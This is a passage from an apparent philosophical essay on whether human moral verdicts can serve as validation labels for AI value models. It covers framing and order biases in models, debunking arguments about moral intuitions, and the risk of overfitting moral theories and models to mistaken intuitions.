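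Wording affects models as well. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) rewrote moral dilemmas to emphasise values that favoured the option a model had not chosen. Three small open models changed their choice in 33% to 43% of cases, compared with 12% to 14% after an ordinary paraphrase. The researchers describe the facts as unchanged, but one of their examples turns "a post with harmful ideology" into "a contested idea raising an open debate". A reader could fairly take these to be different posts, so some of the changed choices may have been reasonable. More vivid wording affected choices in moral dilemmas little more than paraphrasing did. The same was true of emphasising short-term or long-term consequences, except in one model.

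The excerpted discussion in *A moral Turing test* gives more direct evidence that models and people share some biases. In its experiments, a scenario's framing moved models' moral reasoning away from utilitarian standards much as it does people's, and possibly further for GPT-3.5.

Other errors come from the format of the question. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabeling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They argue that earlier conclusions about models' moral judgments do not hold, because the way researchers presented the options distorted the results.

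More capable models still have this problem. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten leading Claude, GPT and Gemini models on 20 dilemmas, using different amounts of reasoning, in 23 configurations. The experiment separately varied whether the question asked about approving or opposing an act, which answer came first and how the answers were labeled. Every configuration had at least one measurable bias. With extended reasoning turned off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of 0.70 towards the word "no" and 0.21 towards whichever answer came second, where 1 is the strongest possible bias.

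GPT-5.6-Luna showed almost no bias when Huang only reversed the question and the order of the answers. But with reasoning turned off, it had a bias of 0.42 towards affirmative verdicts, even when "A" and "B" replaced "yes" and "no". Claude Opus 5 had only small biases at its maximum reasoning setting, though newer models were not consistently better than older ones. Huang also let the models answer in their own words and had another model classify their decisions. The results closely tracked the models' ratings of the same options on a numerical scale, so researchers can avoid much of this error by changing how they ask.

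### Where the biases come from

Cheung and colleagues traced the biases they found to the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Dolan reports that the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 showed a strong preference for inaction and a strong tendency to say "no", while a version without this training showed neither. 404 Media quotes the researchers' warning that the intuitions of lay people and developers "can be a bad guide to moral AI".

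Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, reached a different conclusion about cognitive biases in general. They took two language models, trained each on the instruction data developers had used for the other, and then measured 32 biases, such as anchoring on an irrelevant number. Models that shared the same pretraining, the initial stage of learning from large amounts of text, had more similar biases than models that shared only instruction data.

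The two findings may be compatible. Itzhak and colleagues studied older, smaller models and did not focus on moral judgment, and they think later training can strengthen or weaken tendencies that pretraining created. Whether a bias comes from pretraining or later training matters less for a validation set than it might seem, because both stages draw on what people have written or preferred. A company that removed the bias from one stage could still have bias from the other.

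None of these experiments measures how much of a model's agreement with human verdicts consists of shared mistakes. That would require cases where the right verdict is known independently. The best available substitute may be pairs like the two versions of the disease problem, since a model that reproduces both majority verdicts must have copied at least one error.

### What "right" means in the formula

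The formula works for any standard of rightness, but *a* and *r* depend on which standard the engineers choose. If they only want to predict what people usually say when asked, the usual answer is right by definition. Noise still produces wrong labels, but a bias that most people share does not, so a model that reproduces that bias should be marked correct.

If the standard is reflective judgment, *r* is the probability that a recorded verdict matches the one people would reach on reflection, so at *r* = 0.8 they would change one verdict in five. A model that predicts reflective judgments perfectly would then score 80% against the recorded verdicts, while a model that has learned people's first reactions perfectly would score 100% but get their reflective judgments right only 80% of the time.

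This version of *r* is easier to estimate than one based on independent moral truths, because researchers can ask a sample of the judges to reconsider their verdicts at length. Just asking the question again isn't enough, since most of the reversals Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong observed did not seem to come from reflection.

The engineers would also have to decide whose reflection counts. In Boerstler and colleagues' most closely divided kidney case, 53% of answers favored one patient and 47% the other. If there is a single right choice, at least 47% of those answers were wrong, far more than the 14% that went against people's usual choices. If the standard is each person's reflective view, both choices could be right for different people, and the model's input would have to specify whose view to predict.

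Some shared biases would probably survive reflection too, as the order effects in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 study did. By the reflective standard, a bias that everyone kept after reflection would count as correct, and a model would score higher for having it.

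## Do debunking arguments show that the verdicts are not evidence of right and wrong?

If most people share a bias and keep it after reflection, engineers won't find it by asking more people or asking them to think harder. Another way to look for mistakes is to ask where a moral judgment came from. A debunking argument concludes that a belief loses its support because whatever caused it had nothing to do with its truth. Some philosophers use such arguments against a few moral intuitions, such as the verdict on the footbridge case, while others use them against all moral judgments.

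### How a debunking argument works

Suppose a man tosses a coin to decide whether eating meat is wrong. He may hit on the right answer, but once he remembers how he got it, he has no good reason to keep believing it. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out the general form:

- **Causal premise:** a certain cause explains why a person holds a belief.
- **Epistemic premise:** that cause does not track the truth, meaning that it does not tend to lead people to true beliefs on the subject.
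- **Conclusion:** the person's belief is unjustified.

The causal premise is harder to establish than it looks, because every belief has some causes that have nothing to do with truth. If Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics or come to believe in relativity. That is no objection to relativity, since he also had evidence for it. A debunking explanation has to rule out causes that are connected to the truth, such as evidence.

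Debunking arguments also show at most that someone is not justified in believing a claim, which may still be true. If people have no good reason to think an act is wrong, it does not follow that the act is permissible, and the explanation of why other people think it is permissible may be just as discrediting. Someone who loses one reason for a belief may have others, but Kahane thinks this seldom saves a moral intuition, because people tend to rely on intuition when they have no other reasons left. It would save even fewer labels in a validation set, since most datasets record verdicts without reasons.

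Order effects already support a modest debunking argument, because the order in which people read two cases has no bearing on whether either act is wrong. The arguments below are broader, since they concern causes that affect everyone's verdicts and that changing the questionnaire would not remove.

### Singer and Greene on the footbridge case

Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*, challenges the common view that diverting the trolley is permissible and pushing the man is not. He relies on brain-scanning experiments in which the psychologist Joshua Greene asked people about "personal" dilemmas, such as pushing the man off the footbridge, and "impersonal" ones, such as diverting the trolley with a switch. The personal dilemmas produced more activity in parts of the brain associated with emotion. People who approved of harming someone in a personal way to save more lives took longer to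 answer than people who disapproved, and had more activity in areas associated with reasoning.

Greene argues that the thought of pushing someone to his death sets off an immediate emotional reaction, which most people follow and a few overcome by reasoning. The thought of flipping a switch sets off no such reaction, so people compare the number of deaths.

Singer adds an evolutionary explanation. For most of human history, people lived in small groups and could attack one another only at close range, by hitting, strangling or clubbing, so they evolved a strong reaction against such violence. Nobody could kill with a railway switch until a century or two ago, which is too recent to have affected inherited emotions. Singer argues that it makes no moral difference that one way of killing was possible a million years ago and the other was not, so philosophers should stop looking for a principle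 that justifies the two verdicts. He thinks it is right to sacrifice the one person in both cases.

Singer also describes an experiment in which Haidt told people about an adult brother and sister who have sex once, in secret, using two forms of contraception. They enjoy it and it brings them closer. Most people quickly said it was wrong. They mentioned inbreeding or emotional harm, remembered that the story rules both out, and still kept their verdict. Singer takes this as evidence that intuition produces the verdict and that the reasons come afterwards.

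This is good evidence about how people reach the verdict, but weaker evidence that the verdict is mistaken. Most English speakers can recognize an ungrammatical sentence without being able to state the rule it breaks. Lenman (2015) points out in *Scepticism about Intuition* that the trolley problem is similar, because people feel sure of a difference they cannot explain. He sees this as a reason to look for an explanation, and to give up the intuition if nobody can find one after a long search.

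Greene later put more weight on whether a problem is unfamiliar. Greene (2014), in *Beyond point-and-shoot morality*, argues that a better understanding of moral psychology favors certain forms of consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their results. Dale (2020), in *Neurons and normativity*, summarises the main claim as follows: people should trust conscious reasoning over automatic emotion when they face unfamiliar problems. On this view, an automatic reaction works well only where evolution, culture or experience has had a chance to shape it. A driver's reflexes work well on an ordinary road but may be dangerous the first time she drives on ice.

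### What the experiments add

Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, first questions the evidence. The difference in response times came largely from cases with an obvious answer. In one, a young architect considers pushing his unpleasant boss off a building. Nearly everyone quickly said no, which made approval of personal harm look slow by comparison. When Greene's team left such cases out, they found no reliable difference, and other researchers who reanalysed the original data concluded that the prediction had failed.

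Greene's first definition of "personal" harm was also wrong, as he has conceded. The philosopher Frances Kamm imagines five people sitting on a giant turntable in the trolley's path. Someone can push the turntable to move them out of the way, but it will then crush a bystander. Kamm thinks pushing it is permissible, although this kills the bystander in an up-close, bodily way.

In 2009 Greene and his colleagues proposed a better account. They reported that people object most when someone intends the harm and uses "personal force", meaning that the force that hits the victim comes directly from his own muscles. This fits Cushman and Greene's finding that people think pushing a man is worse than dropping him with a switch. But Berker points out that the team's own data suggest another explanation, because people who condemned the sacrifice also tended to doubt that it was certain to save the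 five. The chance of success matters morally, so some participants may have given a sensible verdict about a case in which the sacrifice might fail.

Berker accepts that the brain scans make some version of Greene's account plausible. His main objection is that the account would not support Singer's conclusion even if it were true. Showing that a verdict came from emotion is not enough to discredit it, since emotions may help people notice what matters, and neither is showing that it has an evolutionary history, since the ability to count and compare deaths has one too. The best version of the argument is that verdicts against pushing carry no weight because they respond to how personal a harm is, which is morally irrelevant.

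The claim that a feature is morally irrelevant is a moral judgment, which no brain scan can establish. Singer and Greene make this judgment in the usual way, by thinking about it. Anyone who accepts it doesn't need the scans, because a verdict that depends on an irrelevant feature is suspect whether emotion or reasoning produced it.

Berker seems to be right about this, but psychology matters more for checking a validation set than it does in his argument. Engineers have to know that a feature affects the labels before they can ask whether it is morally relevant. People are often poor at explaining their own verdicts, so the engineers would need experiments that change one feature at a time. Berker allows neuroscience a limited role of this sort, as a source of hints about where to look.

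Singer presents the debunking argument as a reason to stop testing moral theories against intuitions. But if Berker is right, the argument relies on one intuition (that bodily force doesn't matter) to overrule another (that pushing is worse). Lenman calls this an exercise in reflective equilibrium, the method Singer rejects. Singer replies that if the method lets people throw out any number of their judgments, those judgments can play at most a minor part in choosing between theories. That would be a serious problem if the method threw out most of them, but discarding the verdicts that depend on bodily force would leave the great majority in place.

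### Can the argument be kept from spreading?

A selective debunking argument that rests on evolution may discredit far more than its supporters intend. Greene asks how people can justify ignoring starving children far away if the only reason they feel nothing for them is that their ancestors never dealt with distant strangers. Kahane replies that evolution also explains why people care about children nearby. The same reasoning could therefore lead someone to help every child or to help none.

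Singer expects his own theory to withstand debunking arguments. He says the belief that five deaths are worse than one is a "rational intuition", unlike the reaction against pushing. Evolution favored concern for relatives and for people who return favors, so he doubts it could have produced equal concern for everyone.

Kahane compares this to a man who spends his days counting the blades of grass in his backyard. A visitor objects that his yard isn't special and that he should count all the grass in the world. But if counting grass is pointless, so is counting more of it. Similarly, if the evolutionary origin of people's concern for their families discredits that concern, reasoning that extends it to everyone cannot restore its credibility. Utilitarians also need an account of what makes a life go well, and the belief that pain is bad is one of the easiest to explain by evolution.

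Lenman thinks universal concern may well have an evolutionary explanation. A reputation for kindness may have brought people allies or mates. If early humans rarely met outsiders, a disposition to be kind to everyone would have wasted little effort, and it might have evolved more easily than a selective one. He also denies that an evolutionary explanation always discredits a value. Most people who learn why humans evolved to enjoy sex still believe that it has a place in a good life.

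Kahane concludes that evolutionary arguments undermine none, some or all of our value judgments, and that if they undermine only some, they probably undermine a great many, including very basic ones. He thinks philosophers are wrong to expect utilitarianism to survive these arguments. He suggests that if evolution has influenced some judgments more than others, each should lose support in proportion to that influence.

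People who want to discredit only the footbridge verdict therefore have to choose between two versions of the argument. The evolutionary version also casts doubt on their own beliefs about pain and death. The version about irrelevant features applies only to verdicts that depend on the feature, but it can be no more convincing than the moral judgment that the feature is irrelevant. This second version is much better suited to checking labels. Some participants in Cushman and Greene's study dismissed force as irrelevant without needing a theory of evolution.

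Even a successful argument of this kind does not show which verdict to change. If there is no moral difference between the switch case and the footbridge case, then either both acts are permissible or both are wrong. Singer holds that both are permissible. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who spent years looking for the difference, later decided that a bystander may not divert the trolley either.

### Street's dilemma for moral realists

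Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, extends the argument to all value judgments and uses it against moral realism. She first claims that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. All over the world, people tend to think they have reason to stay alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should repay kindness. Creatures with the opposite values would have put themselves in danger and attacked their young, leaving fewer descendants. Chimpanzees also protect their offspring and return favors, which suggests that some of these tendencies are older than our species.

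Street thinks selection worked on simple tendencies, such as feeling drawn to help someone who has helped you, and that culture and reasoning then built moral beliefs on them. She does not claim that genes dictate these beliefs, but she does think that different tendencies would have led to different beliefs. For example, male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, and a species of thinking lions might have seen nothing wrong with doing so. Street presents the evolutionary story as a hypothesis and says her argument depends only on its outline.

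A realist has to say how these pressures relate to the independent moral truths. Suppose first that there is no relation. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which might arrive, but only by luck. A realist could answer that people have had thousands of years to correct their values by reasoning. Street replies that when people reason about values, they judge some of their values by others, so if all their values are distorted, the ones they use to correct the rest are distorted too.

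Moral intuitions might be related to moral truths because ancestors who could perceive those truths survived more often. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks a simpler one is better. People who felt they ought to return favors gained from cooperating, and they would have gained just as much if there were no moral truths. The simpler hypothesis doesn't assume that moral truths exist, and it better explains why people hold these particular values.

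Street concludes that people should give up realism, and she thinks the sceptical alternative, that most value judgments are wrong, is implausible. On the kind of constructivist view she describes, people have a reason to do something if they would judge that they do in reflective equilibrium. Evolution then doesn't undermine these judgments, because evolved values are part of what makes them true. People can still be wrong, since a judgment they make today might not survive reflection. Richard Joyce starts from a similar premise about evolution but keeps the assumption that moral claims are about objective facts. As Kahane explains, Joyce concludes that no moral belief is justified, though people may do well to keep morality as a useful fiction.

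One realist reply, in *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy*, compares moral beliefs with mathematical ones. Competent mathematicians believe a theorem partly because they understood the proof, so the evolution of their brains and their schooling can't fully explain the belief. If people sometimes recognise moral facts in a similar way, the evolutionary explanation of moral beliefs is also incomplete. This shows that evolution alone doesn't settle the question, but Street disputes that people recognise moral facts this way. The comparison is also imperfect, because mathematicians can show others the proof and moral intuitions may have no equivalent.

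Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the option Street thinks is bad science. He argues that the three main objections to a tracking relation between moral attitudes and moral facts are flawed.

A third reply, associated with the philosopher David Enoch, is that evolution could have led people towards moral truths without anyone perceiving them. If survival is usually good, and evolution made people value what helps them survive, then many of their values will be roughly right. Critics can object that "survival is good" is one of the judgments under suspicion. Enoch's defenders can answer that nobody could show any set of beliefs to be reliable without assuming that some of them are true. That is fair, but because the reply assumes a moral truth, it is more useful to someone who already trusts moral judgment than to someone who doubts it.

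Street's argument is most convincing about values that obviously helped people reproduce, such as loyalty to family. Kahane points out that moral beliefs vary widely across cultures and periods, which would be surprising if evolution explained them all. For example, many people came to condemn slavery in societies that had long accepted it. Street could say that the reformers were extending older values, such as sympathy. But the more steps of reasoning between an evolved tendency and a verdict, the harder it is to show that none of those steps was connected with the truth.

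### The calibration objection

In 1998 the philosopher Robert Cummins argued that nobody can test philosophical intuitions the way a cook can test a new thermometer in ice water and boiling water before relying on it. To check them, a philosopher would need some other way of finding out the truth, and if she had one, she wouldn't need the intuitions. Kim and colleagues apply the same reasoning to people instead of judgments when they express doubts about relying on ethicists. Cummins's objection is that nobody has checked the source of the intuitions, so it doesn't depend on showing that the source is bad or on any claim about evolution or the brain.

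The usual reply is that perception and memory would fail the same test, since people can't check either without relying on both. If every source of belief needed independent confirmation, nobody would be entitled to believe anything.

This is a good answer to the strictest version of the demand, but moral intuition is still harder to check than eyesight. People can check what they see against touch and hearing, and someone who misjudges the height of a step will soon find out. If eating meat is wrong, someone who thinks it permissible can go through life without discovering the mistake. Researchers can catch some moral errors by finding contradictions, such as opposite verdicts on equivalent descriptions. But a set of verdicts could be fully consistent and still be wrong, like the readings of a thermometer that is always five degrees too high.

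The lack of an independent check is a problem for critics of intuition too. Because psychologists can calculate the right answers to probability questions, they have been able to show that people estimate probabilities with unreliable shortcuts. Berker asks how anyone could tell that the emotional reaction against pushing someone is a sloppy shortcut without already knowing which moral answers are right. The calibration objection therefore leaves the reliability of moral labels unknown rather than showing that it is low.

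### Do ethicists use intuitions as evidence?

Herok (2023), in *Intuitions are never used as evidence in ethics*, denies that moral philosophy depends on intuitions in the way these critics assume. He distinguishes the claim "pushing the man is wrong" from the claim "it seems to people that pushing the man is wrong". Philosophers often use claims of the first kind as premises, and these premises are often intuitive, but he argues that philosophers never offer the fact that something seems wrong as evidence that it is wrong. Premises can share a feature without anyone treating that feature as evidence for them. For example, carbon-based life forms write all the premises in philosophy, and nobody counts that in the premises' favor.

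Herok accepts that ethicists use intuitions to discover and clarify ideas and to persuade people, and that a reaction can be evidence of something other than right and wrong. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked, and suggested that many people's first impulse would be to refuse to plug in. That impulse is evidence against the psychological theory that people want only pleasure. Herok denies that Nozick uses it as evidence that people ought to refuse.

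Herok's description fits many published arguments. A typical objection to utilitarianism is that the theory implies that a sheriff should frame an innocent man to prevent a riot, that framing him would be wrong, and that the theory is therefore false. The second premise is about the sheriff's act, not anyone's reaction to it. The description fits less well when an opponent rejects that premise. If the philosopher making the objection has no further argument, it is hard to see what she can appeal to except how the case seems to her and to others.

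Engineers who build validation sets use intuitions as evidence, whether or not ethicists do. If five crowdworkers call an act wrong and the engineers enter "wrong" in the answer key, the workers' reactions are the only support the label has. Herok says philosophers never take this step. His argument could protect moral philosophy from debunking arguments, but it would not protect the validation set unless someone could defend the labels with reasons.

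LaCroix and Luccioni claim that moral benchmarks have no ground truth. The debunking and calibration arguments support a version of this claim that even a moral realist could accept, namely that there may be moral facts but nobody has shown that the labels record them. This version is less damaging because unverified labels may still be mostly right.

Singer has a related objection that would remain even if everyone reported their intuitions perfectly. He argues that a scientific theory has to account for observations, but a moral theory answers the question of what people ought to do and doesn't have to explain why they think as they do. It could contradict all of their ordinary verdicts and still be better than a rival that matched them. If he is right, a value model's low agreement score would not by itself count against it. But he would need to say what does count, and he himself starts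 from a judgment that most people share, that five deaths are worse than one.

### What each argument removes from a set of verdicts

None of these arguments removes any labels if the engineers only want to predict what people say, since a judgment with a disreputable origin is still what people think. If the aim is to match reflective or correct judgments, the results differ:

| Argument | Labels lost if the aim is to match people's reflective judgments | Labels lost if the aim is to match moral truth |
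|---|---|---|
| Bodily force is morally irrelevant | Those people give up once they notice that force explains them | Those that depend on force |
| Street's dilemma, if realism is true | None | All |
| Street's dilemma, if constructivism is true | Those that would not survive reflection | The same ones, because reflection determines what is true |
| Nobody can calibrate moral intuitions | None, because researchers can ask people to reflect | None for certain, but all remain unverified |

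Removing even a few labels can change which model scores higher. Suppose that 10 of 100 labels depend on bodily force. Model A matches all 10 and 84 of the other 90, so it scores 94%. Model B matches 2 of the 10 and 87 of the other 90, so it scores 89%. If the engineers drop the 10 suspect cases, model A scores about 93% and model B about 97%, so they would choose B.

The debunking argument shows only that the 10 original labels lacked support, so the engineers should not reverse them. Reversing them would give model A 84% and model B 95%, which would reward model B for approving of acts that nobody has shown to be permissible. At most, the engineers could require a model to give the same answer about pushing a man as about dropping him, without specifying which answer is right.

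The global argument is much harder to act on. If a realist accepts it, the labels are no guide to moral truth, and a model that matches them all may only be the best imitation of the intuitions evolution produced. Dropping cases wouldn't help, because the remaining ones would be no better. The engineers would also lose their justification for thinking a model shouldn't approve of running over pedestrians.

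Kahane mentions the reply that people know it is wrong to set fire to cats for fun, and are more certain of this than of any premise of the global debunking argument. He adds that this feeling of certainty might itself have a debunking explanation. The reply still seems reasonable, because the argument relies on a sketch of human evolution, a disputed theory of what moral claims mean and a disputed account of when beliefs are justified. Someone could find each of these fairly plausible and still be more confident that setting fire to cats for fun is wrong.

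### The proposal to use evolved intuitions as the target

*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, an essay posted online, takes nearly the opposite view of where moral intuitions come from. It proposes to define the human values an AI system should learn as the preferences about outcomes that humans evolved to have, including the moral intuitions that help them live in groups. A well-known alternative, coherent extrapolated volition, defines human values as what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. The essay objects that nobody knows whether extrapolating people's wishes in this way would settle on one answer.

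The proposal avoids the debunking arguments by setting aside questions about moral truth and treating "what do humans value?" as a question for biology. An evolutionary explanation of a verdict then supports including it in the validation set, because it shows that the verdict reflects a human adaptation rather than a passing fashion. Street's constructivist would also start from evolved values, but would let people reject any that did not survive reflection.

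The essay allows for mistakes in evolved preferences. People evolved to love sugar when it was scarce, and the same taste now contributes to diabetes. Where an evolved preference has become harmful and there is no easy fix, the essay proposes asking what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. This brings back a limited form of the idea the essay set out to replace, for some of the cases where a definition matters most.

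It also admits that evolved intuitions leave many questions open. They count strongly against killing everyone and generally in favor of fairness, but they don't settle how to balance individual freedom against the needs of a group. Because they would rank only some outcomes, a validation set based on them would need many blank labels.

One commenter objects that human values conflict and include ambition and the desire to dominate, which would be dangerous in an AI system. The essay's author replies that the definition covers only what the great majority of people share. The commenter answers that evolved concern is often for one's own tribe, and that concern for all of humanity is a late and unusual development. In the essay, the author argues that evolved fairness applies to every member of a society, which now means everyone because trade connects the world.

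That step looks more like a moral conclusion than a biological one. Favoring one's own group may be as much an adaptation as fairness is, and evolutionary psychology gives no reason to record one as a value and the other as a flaw. Engineers who wanted to leave out hostility to strangers would have to judge for themselves that it is bad. This is the position Berker describes, in which people use science to identify a tendency and moral judgment to decide what to do about it.

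The proposal would also change little about how labels are collected today. The essay concedes that much of evolutionary psychology consists of plausible but untested stories, and that the field would have to advance enormously before it could describe human values in detail. Until then, the main way to learn people's moral intuitions is to ask them. The engineers would end up with much the same verdicts as before, but they would read a high score as evidence about human nature rather than about right and wrong.

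The essay agrees with Greene on one practical point, that evolved reactions are likely to be least dependable in situations unlike those in which they evolved. One of its examples is how to treat a digital copy of a human mind. Testing a value model on everyday cases about lying and stealing would reveal little about how it handles a question like that, and people's first reactions to the question may be the least trustworthy labels.

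## Can a value model overfit to moral intuitions?

Philosophers often amend a moral theory to fit one more intuitive verdict. If that verdict was mistaken, the amended theory will repeat the mistake in other cases. Several writers have argued that this is overfitting, and that philosophers should accept simpler theories even if they conflict with some intuitions. A value model trained on moral verdicts can overfit in the same way. It can also go wrong in ways that more verdicts of the same kind will not reveal.

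### Hanson's curve-fitting argument

The economist Robin Hanson compares looking for moral principles to drawing a curve through points on a graph. In *Why Health Is Not Special* (Hanson, 2002), the points are people's intuitions about particular cases and the curve is a set of principles. A wiggly curve can pass through every point, while a straight line will miss many of them. A bend in the points probably reflects a real bend if the measurements are precise, but it may well be an accident if they are rough.

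Hanson scores each set of principles by multiplying its prior by its likelihood. The prior is how probable the principles seemed before anyone looked at the verdicts, and it is usually higher for simple principles. The likelihood is how probable these verdicts would be if the principles were true and people made mistakes at a certain rate. He concludes that the more error people expect in their intuitions, the simpler the principles they should prefer.

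Suppose a philosopher has judges' verdicts on ten trolley cases, and that the correct moral principle is simple: a person may divert a trolley to save a larger number, but may not use someone's body to stop it. Eight verdicts agree with this principle. The other two involve foreign tourists. The judges said it is permissible to push a tourist off the bridge to save five locals, and wrong to divert the trolley away from five tourists if it will then kill one local. The philosopher can keep the principle and accept two mismatches, or add an exception for each tourist case and match all ten verdicts.

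Let *e* be the chance that any one verdict is mistaken, and assume that mistakes are independent. If the plain principle is true, the probability of these ten verdicts is (1 − *e*)⁸*e*². If the version with exceptions is true, it is (1 − *e*)¹⁰. The exceptions therefore make the verdicts more probable by a factor of:

((1 − *e*) / *e*)²

The factor is 361 with an error rate of 5%, but only 16 with an error rate of 20%. If the philosopher initially thought the plain principle 50 times as probable as the version with these two exceptions, she should accept the exceptions at 5% and reject them at 20%.

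She then tries both versions on 100 new cases, 20 of which have tourists in the same positions. The results depend on what sort of mistakes the new verdicts contain:

| New verdicts | Average matches for the plain principle | Average matches with the exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| All are correct | 100 | 80 |
| Each has a 20% chance of being a random slip | 80 | 68 |
| The judges are prejudiced against tourists in all 20 tourist cases | 80 | 100 |

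The version with exceptions matches all 100 cases if the judges were prejudiced, but if they made random slips, it matches only 64 of the 80 ordinary cases and 4 of the 20 tourist cases. The original ten verdicts would be the same either way, so the philosopher could not tell from them whether she had fitted slips or prejudice.

Hanson looks for signs that an intuition is prone to error. He thinks philosophers widely accept two such signs, that the intuition arose from accidents of history and that it serves a person's own group without the person realising. He argues that intuitions about health care show both signs, because caring for the sick evolved partly as a way of showing loyalty to allies. He would therefore base moral principles mainly on other intuitions and then apply those principles to health care. The general argument is stronger than this application, which relies on an evolutionary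 account that Hanson largely developed himself.

As early as 2001, Yudkowsky remarked in *Re: Engaging Bioethics*, a message about a draft of Hanson's paper, that the draft's concepts sounded like something a maturing AI would come up with to learn human ethics.

### Counterexamples as noisy data

Much of the later debate concerns the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. Suppose a woman looks at a clock that, unknown to her, stopped exactly twelve hours ago. She believes it is noon, has a good reason to, and is right. Most people still deny that she knows it is noon. Edmund Gettier published counterexamples of this kind in 1963, and most philosophers took them to refute the definition.

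Weatherson (2003) argues in *What Good are Counterexamples?* that a simple, systematic theory can be good enough to outweigh intuitions that contradict it. He points out that ethicists already reason this way about utilitarianism. People often feel that the act with the best results is wrong, but few philosophers treat one such case as immediately fatal to the theory. Weatherson does not think a theory can contradict nearly all intuitions and still be true. In his view, a counterexample does less damage if the case is obscure, the intuition is weak or someone can explain why people have it. Ichikawa, however, argues in *Explaining Away Intuitions* that explaining an intuition away is harder than philosophers have sometimes appreciated.

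Weinberg's *Knowledge, Noise, and Curve-fitting* builds on Hanson and sums up the lesson as "more noise means simpler curves". Weinberg grants that verdicts about cases are mostly reliable. He worries about Weatherson's approach because philosophers have no good way to compare how natural or elegant two theories are. Experiments on order and framing give at least some idea of how noisy the verdicts are. He adds that the noisiest kinds of case should have the least power to complicate a theory.

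By that rule, an ethicist should be slower to amend a theory because of the switch case than because of the footbridge case, since the order in which cases are presented strongly affects verdicts on the switch case. But stable verdicts can share a bias. If bodily force doesn't matter morally, the footbridge verdict may be the more misleading of the two, and its stability would make this hard to detect.

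The philosopher Timothy Williamson thinks much of philosophy suffers from overfitting. *Heuristics* (Williamson, 2023) compares false counterexamples to fool's gold. *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom* (Williamson, 2023), a draft chapter of his 2024 book on overfitting, borrows the term "error-fragile" for methods in which a single mistake can do lasting damage. If philosophers permanently abandon a theory whenever it conflicts with one accepted verdict, they will eventually abandon a true theory because of a false verdict.

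Williamson illustrates the danger of the opposite reaction, which is to keep amending the theory. Given any *n* points on a graph with different horizontal positions, there is an equation of this form that passes through all of them:

*y* = *a*₁*x*ⁿ⁻¹ + *a*₂*x*ⁿ⁻² + … + *a*ₙ

The *n* adjustable numbers *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are the equation's degrees of freedom. If some points are wrong, the curve will go through those too, and it will probably miss the next point someone measures. Adding another term makes the curve fit the new point, but may change its shape greatly, especially far from the existing points. A straight line would have missed some points from the start, and the bad ones would have stood out. Williamson's main objection to flexible theories is that they don't expose errors in the data this way.

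### Kant on marriage and the growth of trolley cases

Powers's *Moral Overfitting* applies this criticism to ethics. Kant held that people must always treat humanity, in themselves and in anyone else, as an end and never merely as a means. This principle doesn't distinguish between men and women, yet Kant also defended the superiority of husbands over wives. Powers suggests that the theory looks as if someone had added an assumption to match the common opinion that unequal marriage was acceptable. Powers is describing the theory, not how Kant arrived at it.

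With the added assumption, the theory would also justify unequal incomes and unequal treatment in public life. If the principle had stayed rigid, the accepted verdict on marriage would have conflicted with it, giving Kant a reason to doubt the verdict. This seems to be the best part of Powers's argument, because it shows how a principle can help people find bad labels without knowing in advance which ones are bad.

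The example differs from ordinary overfitting because many of Kant's contemporaries would presumably have approved of unequal incomes and unequal treatment in public life as well, so a validation set of their verdicts would have scored the sexist version of the theory higher than the egalitarian one, as in the last row of the tourist table.

Powers also worries about the growing number of trolley cases. The index of a 2022 book by Frances Kamm lists 25 of them, many with variations. In one of Kamm's cases, a trolley and a tractor are both heading for five people, and if someone diverts the trolley, it will hit a person whose body will stop the tractor. Philosophers typically revise their principles when a new case produces an unwelcome result. Powers sees the same habit in work on self-defense and moral responsibility, and notes that ethicists have no agreed method for guarding against overfitting.

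Scientists often hold back some data to test a finished theory, but Powers doubts that ethicists can simply copy them. It isn't clear which moral verdicts ethicists should hold back, or whether they have enough good ones to spare. Philosophers already know the famous cases, so they could hardly keep those from influencing the theory. Checking a theory against what most other theories imply wouldn't help either, because the theories agree about easy cases such as promise-breaking, and the aim is to find out which theory is right about the hard ones.

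Powers would choose cases more carefully and use simplicity only to break ties between theories that are otherwise equally good. A tiebreaker is too weak to prevent overfitting, because an overfitted theory usually matches more of the existing verdicts than a simpler one does. In the tourist example, the version with exceptions matches more verdicts, 10 to 8, so the tiebreaker doesn't apply. Hanson's method can reject the exceptions because it allows a simpler principle to win even when it matches the verdicts less well.

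### What held-out verdicts can catch

AI researchers have far more moral verdicts than philosophers do, so they can easily hold some back for testing. How much this helps depends on what has gone wrong.

**Memorising cases.** A value model could memorise the verdict on every training case and learn nothing else. It would match all of those verdicts but could only guess on new cases. If these were yes-or-no cases with both answers equally common, it would score about 50%. The philosopher Daniel Greco gives a scientific example in *Biting Bullets*, a post about Williamson's book. A model with about 100 adjustable numbers perfectly fits a biologist's 100 measurements of plant growth but makes poor predictions about a new plant.

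Held-out verdicts reveal memorisation only if the cases are new. Leaked test items and close variants of training cases would both hide it. If a man lies to his sister about a loan in the training set, and a man tells his brother the same lie in the validation set, a model that has memorised the first case may get the second right without having learned anything general about lying.

**Fitting shared biases.** Testing a model against held-out verdicts cannot reveal a bias that those verdicts contain, and a model that reproduces their errors can outscore one that makes none. Such a model is not overfitted in the usual engineering sense, because it predicts new labels very well. But it has still fitted errors, and if the aim is to be right, its verdicts are worse than those of the error-free model.

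Williamson briefly considers an AI system trained on a vast number of human answers to thought experiments. He accepts that it might learn to answer new ones as people do. But he argues that where mental shortcuts lead people astray, the system would not show which of their answers are true.

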